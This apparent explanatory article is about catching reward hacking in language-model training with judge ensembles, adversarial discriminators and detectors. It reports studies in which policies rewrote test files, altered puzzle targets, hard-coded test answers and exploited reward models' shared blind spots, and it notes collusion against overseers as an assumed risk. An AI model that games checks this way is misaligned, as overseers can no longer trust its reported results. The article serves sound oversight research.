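# Using ensembles and adversarial discriminators to catch bad behaviour in AI models

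## What it means to set AI models against each other

Developers train AI models partly by trial and error. The model produces an answer, a scorer grades it, and training makes answers with high grades more likely. This is called reinforcement learning, and its results depend heavily on the scorer. If a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or code, a short program can score it. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers increasingly use a second AI model to score those. Both kinds of scorer make mistakes, and a model trained long enough against a flawed scorer tends to find the flaws.

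Researchers have tried two main ways to make scorers harder to fool. One is to use an ensemble, which is several scorers at once. The other is adversarial training, which trains the scorer in a contest with the model it scores. People often describe both as setting models against each other, although only adversarial training involves a contest.

### A coding model that can edit its tests

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment in which a model solves arithmetic puzzles. Given the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 43, for example, the model has to write an expression that uses each number once and equals 43, such as 8 × 5 + 3. It can edit two Python files: solution.py, which contains the puzzle and a blank for the expression, and test.py, which checks the answer. So it can fill in the blank honestly, or it can cheat by swapping the target for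 an easier one or rewriting test.py so that the check always passes.

The coding model is the policy, the model whose outputs are evaluated during training or supervision. The tests are a verifier, which automatically checks whether the policy succeeded. A judge is any model that evaluates another model's output. In this example, a second model could read both files and decide whether the expression solves the original puzzle. A reward model is a judge trained on human preferences to give each output a numerical score, which is used as the reward.

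Training in this environment uses a proxy reward, which is 1 if test.py reports success and 0 otherwise. The gold reward, a better measure of what the developers wanted, is 1 only if the expression solves the puzzle as originally set. Khalifa and colleagues used the gold reward only for evaluation. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways the designers did not want. In this puzzle, an output counts as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its gold reward is 0.

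Two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to exploit the loophole. Khalifa and colleagues then trained models to imitate about 15,600 worked examples before reinforcement learning. The examples came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, which had cheated in roughly 1.2% of them without being told to. Those few cases were enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that had not hacked before, to reach a hacking rate of 96%. It almost always hacked by rewriting test.py, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had seen no examples changed the target every time.

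The behaviour also occurs in coding. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that on hard problems nearly every frontier coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of deriving it, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the exception. The behaviour does not necessarily increase with each generation. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

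### The training objective

The standard objective, as Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, set it out, is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's output, r(x, y) is the reward and π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward over prompts and outputs, and it pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, even if the score comes from cheating. The rest of the objective is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model's output probabilities. For each prompt, it is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the outputs that the policy now produces, so an output adds more to the penalty the further its probability has risen. β sets the weight of the penalty. The objective has the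 same form whether r comes from a reward model or from a verifier.

The penalty exists because the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the point in statistical terms: the penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind on which the reward model was trained. The reward model's scores are unreliable for output that is further away.

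How much protection this gives depends on the starting model. The policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

At the optimum, each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) points out that two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their starting odds relative to each other. Suppose that on a hard puzzle the starting model fails 98.9% of the time, edits the tests 1% of the time and finds the right expression 0.1% of the time, and that the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1. Editing the tests and solving the puzzle both earn a reward of 1, which multiplies their weights by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The optimal policy then edits the tests on about 90% of attempts and solves the puzzle on about 9%. Failures nearly disappear, but cheating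 is still ten times as likely as solving, because the KL penalty does nothing to favour the honest answer over the hack.

Experiments support this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a policy on the same puzzle with three settings of β, one of them zero, and hacking stayed above 96% at all three. In their version, 10% of the worked examples contained hacks, so the penalty kept the policy close to a model that had already learned to hack. They add that the penalty works on tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time, and a hacked file can share most of its tokens with an honest one. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that when an AI judge replaced the tests, reward hacking was similar at every penalty weight from 0 to 0.1. The hacking was measured by a stronger judge that took no part in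 the training. Many developers now rely on the scorer alone to prevent hacking. They have dropped the penalty because, as Mittal and colleagues note, several groups got better performance without it.

### Redundancy and competition

In an ensemble, several judges score the same output and a rule combines their scores, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. (An ensemble can also consist of several generating models whose answers a developer compares.) The judges need not compete or see each other's verdicts. The ensemble protects through redundancy, because the policy has to satisfy all of them. For the puzzle, a developer might combine the tests with a model that looks for changes to the files and another that works through the arithmetic. If three judges each missed one hack in ten, all three would miss only one in a thousand if their errors were independent, but still one in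 ten if they missed the same hacks.

Adversarial training uses two models with conflicting goals. One model, the policy, produces outputs, and the other judges them. The judge is often a discriminator, which learns to tell the policy's outputs from examples of good work. When the discriminator mistakes a policy's output for one of these examples, training rewards the policy and penalises the discriminator. Damani and colleagues added a discriminator to the tests in the puzzle task, and the hacking rate fell to 1%.

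In ordinary training against a judge, only the policy adapts. It moves towards anything that raises its score, including outputs the judge scores highly by mistake. The same is true with a fixed ensemble. Once a rule has combined the members' scores, the ensemble is another fixed r(x, y) in the objective. It is harder to satisfy than one judge, but enough training may still turn up outputs that every member wrongly accepts. A discriminator that keeps learning makes r change along with the policy, so a hack that raises the score early in training can stop working later. The drawback is instability, which Damani and colleagues reduced through engineering but did not eliminate.

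Developers can combine ensembles and adversarial discriminators, for example by including an adversarially trained judge in an ensemble. Both methods assume that the models will not collude against the overseer instead of checking each other.

### Two kinds of hack

In April 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested that the right remedy for a hack depends on how simple the hack is compared with the behaviour the developers want.

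Some hacks are idiosyncratic. In an old video game, a model might stumble on a sequence of movements that triggers a bug and gives it an enormous score. The sequence needs a long description and is useless in any other game. Millidge compared this to overfitting, in which a model memorises accidental details of its training data, and expected the usual remedies for overfitting to work. Larger models and more varied tasks should make such hacks rarer. Ensembles should help too, since a hack that exploits one judge's quirks is unlikely to work on a judge with different quirks.

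Other hacks are simple and carry over from task to task. "Find the tests and make them pass" works in almost any coding task because almost every coding task has tests, so more variety in training does not help. Neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions, and Millidge argues that this kind of hack is both simpler than honest work and at least as well rewarded, so honest behaviour lasts only until the model finds the hack during training. A strong KL penalty or a shorter training run can delay that, but increasingly limits capability. He preferred to make cheating harder than doing the task, by training a detector (a judge that has learned to recognise bad behaviour) against a model that is rewarded for cheating.

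Millidge presented this as early thinking, with no experiments to support it. The hypothesis is both that hacks differ in this way and that each kind needs its own remedy.

There is fair evidence for the difference. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on the puzzle, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among the solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% afterwards. The models also cheated differently than they had on the puzzle, by writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into their code. A general tendency to go for the reward carried over, as Millidge's account of simple hacks would predict.

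Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test, training a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the verifier's overall error rate fixed. Before training, about 13% of the answers that earned reward were wrong. Training cut that share to 2.5% when each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem. When a single wrong answer worked on all 64, the share averaged 16% after training, a rise well within the noise. With a learning rate three times as large, so that each training step changed the model more, the share in the 64-problem case rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

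This pattern arises because the problems share the model's weights, so a wrong answer becomes less likely on every problem when one problem rejects it and more likely when one accepts it. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the model, the pattern disappeared. But the protection against narrow hacks failed at the two largest learning rates, where training amplified even the one-problem hack in every run. The experiment also tests only part of Millidge's distinction. It varies how widely a hack works but not how simple it is, since every hack is a two-digit number.

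The result does help in choosing which of a verifier's errors to fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equally many errors, so counting errors would not have distinguished them. At the larger learning rate, removing the one wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every problem left the model's true accuracy 38 points higher than removing scattered errors did. At the smaller rate, the gap was only 8 points.

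The evidence for pairing hacks with remedies is weaker. Editing test.py is about as simple and general as a hack can be, yet comparing the returned files with the originals catches it every time without adversarial training. An ensemble that included this check would be enough. The same comparison would miss the answers that the models wrote into their HumanEval code, because no test file changes. Whether a hack is simple may therefore matter less than whether any judge checks the right place, and an adversarially trained detector is worth using mainly when nobody knows in advance where to look.

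### What each arrangement needs

The obvious alternative to these arrangements is to train on the gold reward. That is easy in the puzzle, because a few lines of code can check the arithmetic. Most tasks that developers care about have no such check, or have one that costs too much to run on every output. The arrangements differ in what they require in place of that check.

| Arrangement | What it needs at the start | In the puzzle task |
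|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Several judges that differ from one another | The tests, a check for changed files, a model that redoes the arithmetic |
| Discriminator | Examples of good work, usually with a verifier | Solved puzzles with the test file left alone |
| Detector | Labelled cheating, or a way to produce it | Outputs that pass only because of an edit |

An ensemble is the easiest setup to build, because any developer with access to a few models can start one. Running each judge adds to the cost of every output, and the hard part is finding judges that truly differ.

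Damani and colleagues state that their method assumes both a verifier and a moderate number of demonstrations. When they removed the verifier and trained on the discriminator's score alone, the policy hacked little but hardly improved at the puzzle. It had learned what good work looks like but not how to get the right answer. Some of the demonstrations could be flawed, since one in ten contained a hack, but the need for demonstrations is a problem for tasks that nobody has yet done well.

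Labelled examples of cheating are scarcer than examples of good work, though less scarce than they used to be. One public dataset, Terminal Wrench, contains 3,632 recorded exploits from 331 environments. Sometimes a rule can supply the labels. Every hack in the puzzle requires editing a file, so Khalifa and colleagues point out that a tamper check is enough to penalise hacking, without knowing the right answer. Labels can also help before reinforcement learning begins, by filtering the examples a model imitates, which requires a one-time, exact check of every example. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples from the 15,600 that their model imitated, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later training and the gold reward rose to about 0.78, the best result of any remedy they tried.

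## Choosing judges that do not make the same mistakes

Adding a judge to an ensemble helps only on cases where the new judge is right and the others are wrong. When two judges accept an output, either the output is good or both have missed the same fault, and their verdicts look the same either way. Their agreement is evidence that the output is good only to the extent that they fail on different cases, which a developer can measure.

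### How often two judges miss the same fault

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, define false agreement as two models accepting the same false claim. The arithmetic is the same for bad outputs of any kind. Take only the bad outputs, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of them that each judge wrongly accepts. Let E₁ be 1 when the first judge accepts and 0 when it rejects, and define E₂ in the same way for the second. The false-agreement rate, FA, is the average of E₁ × E₂. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is that average minus the product of their separate averages, or FA − p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the error correlation ρ, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable is √(p(1−p)). Rearranged, this becomes

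FA = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest is the extra overlap from judges finding the same cases hard.

Suppose one judge accepts 10% of bad outputs and a second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of bad outputs. At ρ = 0.3, the correlation term adds about two percentage points, which raises the rate to about 2.5%, five times as high. The rate can never exceed 5%, because the second judge accepts only 5% of bad outputs. The first judge would reject 90% of the bad outputs that the second accepts if their errors were independent, but only about half of them at ρ = 0.3.

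### What a panel is worth in independent votes

For larger panels, researchers often convert the average correlation into an effective number of votes. The average of k independent votes has variance σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of one vote. If every pair of votes has error correlation φ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k−1)φ. The panel is then only as precise as a smaller number of independent votes:

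effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same mean correlation could never raise that above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

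All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges gave a unanimous answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent errors.

People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the errors are debatable, but this ambiguity cannot explain most of the result. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third on which the annotators were most divided. Even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes, and on a test of choosing the better of two responses it was worth 1.99. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456.

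Other panels look similar. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between 0.49 and 0.71 among 13 judges, which would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of 1.4 to 2.0 independent votes. Juries that sample one model repeatedly are even worse, with error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026).

A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, and the panel beat every one of them despite having only about 2.6 effective votes. Kohli's panel was 2.5 to 6.5 points behind its best member on three datasets and 0.2 points ahead on the fourth, which is within noise. The benefit of voting depends on how good the members are as well as on their redundancy, and the formula measures only redundancy.

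### When a vote loses to its best member

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Voting missed some of these answers because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

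The weaker models alone don't explain why the majority vote did poorly. Some were much less accurate than others, as low as 58%, and weak models can outvote a strong one. But a majority vote of fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would be correct about 98% of the time.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes a limit on combining models' answers. Let β be the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Any rule that returns one of the models' answers is wrong on all of those questions, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. Chen's models answered questions instead of judging outputs, but the same limit applies to judges, because no vote can reject a hack that every judge accepts.

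With three or more judges, average correlation does not determine β. In the example below, judges A, B and C are each wrong on two of the four cases, and any two of them are wrong together on exactly one. Every pair therefore has a correlation of zero in both columns.

| Case | Panel 1: judges that are wrong | Panel 2: judges that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | None |
| 2 | A | A, B |
| 3 | B | A, C |
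| 4 | C | B, C |

All three judges fail together on a quarter of the cases in panel 1 and never in panel 2. A developer who looked only at the pairwise correlations could not tell the panels apart.

Real models resemble panel 1 more than their correlations suggest. Chen found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The ratio of observed to predicted shared failures grew with the number of models, from about 1 with two models to about 2.5 with 67. With only 17 such problems, the ratio for 67 models could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4.

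The form of the question also affects how often models fail together. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each correctly. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model got the same ten questions wrong. A panel's record on multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often its members fail together on open-ended work, where developers need judges most.

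Chen also tested all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, a trio's majority vote did worse than its best member, by 10 points on hard questions and 2 on easy ones. Diversity helped when the members were about equally accurate. Three different models, whose errors correlated at 0.42, beat three samples from the best model, whose errors correlated at 0.80, by an average of 2.7 points. The gain on mathematics was 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

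### Judges from different families

A common way to seek independent errors is to choose judges from different developers or model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged the same true and false claims from five datasets, giving 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

Gorbett and colleagues read each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. The first was the model's output, the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The second was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to recognise truth from the model's internal activations. Some researchers had hoped that models with similar outputs would differ more internally. Because the outputs strongly favoured "Yes", they adjusted the threshold for accepting a claim until the outputs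 and probes accepted the same number.

The table splits false agreement into the two terms of the formula. Its probes are mass-mean probes, which compare the average activations for true and false claims. The family comparison leaves out two families with only one model each.

| Judges compared | Chance overlap, p₁p₂ | Correlation term | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
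| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Probes, same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Probes, different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

Probes shared fewer errors than outputs did, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the outputs. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples and the outputs were not.

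Mixing model families lowered the correlation between mass-mean probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 over all pairs, but false agreement fell by only about one percentage point. With a second type of probe, it did not fall at all. The effect was small because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and mixing families removed only part of that half. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

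Choosing the least correlated pair of judges could even backfire. On a set of simple factual claims, that pair had a false-agreement rate of 4.9%, against 0.6% for the best pair, because its judges made many more mistakes, even though those mistakes were less correlated.

Model family was also a poor guide to shared mistakes in Kohli's panel. The correlation between judges from the same family was only 0.047 higher than between judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard cases.

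### Finding shared errors without labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this by asking judges about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a judge that accepts both must be wrong about one, and we can tell this without knowing which. If two judges both accept both claims, they must share an error. The rate at which this happens is called the consistency floor, and it is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement.

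Suppose two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. In the other four pairs, at least one judge accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which is indistinguishable from a correct answer without labels.

The floor therefore catches self-contradiction but misses consistent mistakes. After the adjustment for the "Yes" bias, it accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement between outputs, depending on the dataset. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the share fell as low as 5%, because that training had made them more consistent. A low floor does not prove safety, and the judges a developer would most like to use will tend to have the lowest floors.

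Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out the false claims among those that two models had accepted. Given one false and one true claim from that group, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on and about 65% of the time on unfamiliar datasets. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier did no better with both models' activations than with one model's. The best way to find errors that the two weak judges shared was to use a stronger judge, since a more accurate truth probe did better than the classifier.

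These results are for fixed claims that the models had not written. Errors may overlap more when models judge each other's work, but the study did not test this.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

A drawback of stronger judges is that they tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and those of 349 models to about 12,000. Among the 71 models, two that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among the 349, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models that had neither in common.

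Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected of independent models with the same accuracy. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

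*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions. But that figure overstates the flaws the models share, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if a forecaster judged the evidence perfectly.

The formula shows how accuracy and similarity trade off. Two judges that each accept 10% of bad outputs, with a correlation of 0.3, jointly accept 3.7%. If a newer pair each accept 5% but have a correlation of 0.5, they jointly accept about 2.6%. The newer pair is safer overall, but more than half of each judge's mistakes now also pass the other judge, up from 37%. As models improve, a second judge of the same kind catches a smaller share of the first judge's mistakes, and silent failures make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

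### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also bias a judge's scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. Grading this way inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

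Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. This is a correlation, since nobody has yet found a way to make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities.

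*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families all favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The judges compared pairs of answers, and the study measured how often each family's answers won under its own judge and under the other three. Gemma's answers, for example, won 54.3% of comparisons under a Gemma judge and 45.9% under the others. Keeping the answers the same and changing only the judge separates favouritism from quality. Testing only whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to those of other families made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

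Familiarity may explain much of judges' favouritism towards answers from their own model family. On average, a judge gave each token in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave to tokens in other answers. Accounting for this reduced the measured favouritism by 61%.

Hiding the models' names does not stop judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign that judges favoured their own family's answers in any of the three families it checked.

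How closely a judge is related to the policy matters as much as how closely two judges are related to each other. A judge from the policy's own family may score the policy's outputs too highly, including for faults the two models share. Developers can check for this with Awuni and colleagues' test, in which judges from several families score the same policy outputs, to see whether the related judge consistently gives higher scores.

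### A procedure for choosing a second judge

The evidence favours measuring candidates directly over relying on their family or general reputation.

1. **Collect labelled cases.** These should include good outputs and plenty of bad ones, with the kinds of hack that the developer fears. Kohli's estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 cases. False agreement needs more bad outputs than that, since a rate of 2.5% would produce only seven or eight shared misses in 300.

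2. **Record every verdict separately.** For each judge, count how many bad outputs it accepts and how many good ones it rejects. If the judges compare answers in pairs, show each pair in both orders. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, reversing the order changed the winner in 55% of pairs.

3. **Count the shared misses.** Compute the correlation for each pair of judges, and compare the observed rate of false agreement with p₁p₂. For three or more judges, count directly how often all of them accept a bad output, because the correlations cannot supply that number.

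4. **Compare the candidates by false agreement.** Suppose the current judge accepts 10% of bad outputs. One candidate accepts 5% and has a correlation of 0.5 with the current judge, which gives a false-agreement rate of 3.8%. Another accepts 15% but has a correlation of only 0.1, which gives 2.6%. The less accurate candidate is the better partner here, but it would lose that advantage if its correlation were above about 0.21. Among Kohli's 36 pairs of judges the lowest correlation was 0.16, so a much weaker judge will seldom be different enough to win.

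5. **Decide whether agreement is safe to act on.** Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, offer a rule for panels that check facts. They treat a panel as high-risk if its average correlation on false claims exceeds 0.15, unanimous false acceptance is more than 1.5 times the independent rate, and a statistical test rules out chance. With three small judges, unanimous false acceptance was 3.1 times the independent rate for claims with altered numbers and 18.1 times for claims with altered names.

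When a panel is high-risk, Zhou and Lin have the same judges recheck every claim the majority accepted, using a trusted reference text. In their tests, this eliminated unanimous false acceptances. When the references came from an automatic search, the panel still accepted fewer false claims than before the recheck, but it also rejected more true ones. The developer therefore has to check the cases on which the judges agree, because checking only disagreements would miss every error they share.

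These measurements also go out of date. Zhou and Lin found that a panel assessed as safe on one mix of claims could need a new assessment when the mix changed. Training a policy against the judges changes the mix. A hack that both judges miss may be rare in the labelled cases but common after a few thousand training steps, so the developer needs to repeat the count during training, using new labelled outputs from the policy.

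## Combining several judges' scores into one training reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each output, so a developer with several judges has to choose a rule for combining their scores. The rule determines how much a policy can gain from an output that fools some of the judges.

### Three rules and an example

Suppose that k judges give an output the scores r₁ to r_k. Developers usually combine them in one of three ways:

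- the mean, μ = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- the minimum, or worst case, which is the lowest of the scores
- the mean minus a variance penalty, μ − λσ², where σ² is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean and λ is a weight that the developer sets

The table shows the reward each rule gives to three outputs, with λ set to 0.5. Output A is decent, output B fools two of the three judges, and output C is a hack that every judge misses.

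| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.0, 3.5, 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| C | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks B above A because two mistaken high scores outweigh one accurate low score. The other two rules rank A above B. All three rank C highest.

The variance penalty ranks A above B only if λ is above about 0.22. That threshold depends on the units of the scores. If every judge's scores were twice as large, the means would double but the variances would quadruple, and the threshold would fall to 0.11. A value of λ that works for one set of judges may therefore be wrong for another. The cautious rules can also penalize an excellent output, because the scores would look the same if B were excellent and the third judge had misread it.

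These rules only make sense if the judges' scores are comparable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models do not guarantee this. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, and only the difference between the two scores matters, so it could add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and fit the data equally well. Under a rule that takes the lowest score, a judge that happened to score everything three points lower than the others would nearly always set the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

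### The first experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the three rules in a simulation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, in place of human judgement. It labelled pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train five much smaller proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. The five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, about as often as human annotators disagree.

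When a policy optimises a single proxy, the gold reward typically rises and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. Coste and colleagues first tested best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the judges pick one, with n up to 12,500. Using the minimum score or a variance penalty did not lead to overoptimisation, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles finished up to 30% above the average single proxy with clean labels and up to 75% above it with noisy ones.

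The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered its performance considerably. The judges' disagreement helps to explain why the mean did worse. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean, as the policy drifted towards outputs like B, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty.

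Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time.

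This variety was useful. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used the largest models to pick the best of several candidates, and a larger reward model compared that pick with the starting policy's ordinary output.

| Judge that picked the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

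The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum generally did worse than the alternatives. Cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the summarisation task. This may explain why the two studies' results differ. Coste and colleagues used tiny proxy reward models and noisy labels, so each member made many errors that the others didn't share, and a cautious rule could suppress them.

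Some hacks fooled every member, as C does in the example. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant began to write about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are good near its training examples but poor far from them, where reinforcement learning pushes the policy and where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

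The evaluation was affected too, because the larger reward model that measured success had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When the researchers replaced it with PaLM 2, a general-purpose model that had not been trained on this data, they found more reward hacking.

Running a full ensemble takes a lot of compute, but its members can share most of the network to reduce this. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a single reward model with three output layers reached gold rewards similar to those of three separate models. The three output layers share even more than separate models with the same pretraining do, so they are unlikely to catch more of the hacks that all of those models miss.

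### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why no rule of this kind can deal with C. Once the judges are on a common scale, judge j's score for an output can be written as

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the output's true quality, c is an error that every judge makes on that output and uⱼ is an error that only judge j makes. If these errors are independent of each other and the J judges are equally noisy, then

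variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

The first line is another form of the formula for effective votes. Adding judges averages out their individual errors but does not reduce c. The second line gives the expected value of σ², which the variance penalty subtracts, and it does not contain c. Taking the minimum does not help either, because c raises the lowest score as much as the others.

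No statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can separate an output's quality from an error that all the judges share, because lowering the quality and raising the shared error by the same amount leaves every score unchanged. For example, three scores of 4 may mean a quality of 4 and no error, or a quality of 0 and a shared error of 4. Only information from outside the panel can distinguish these cases.

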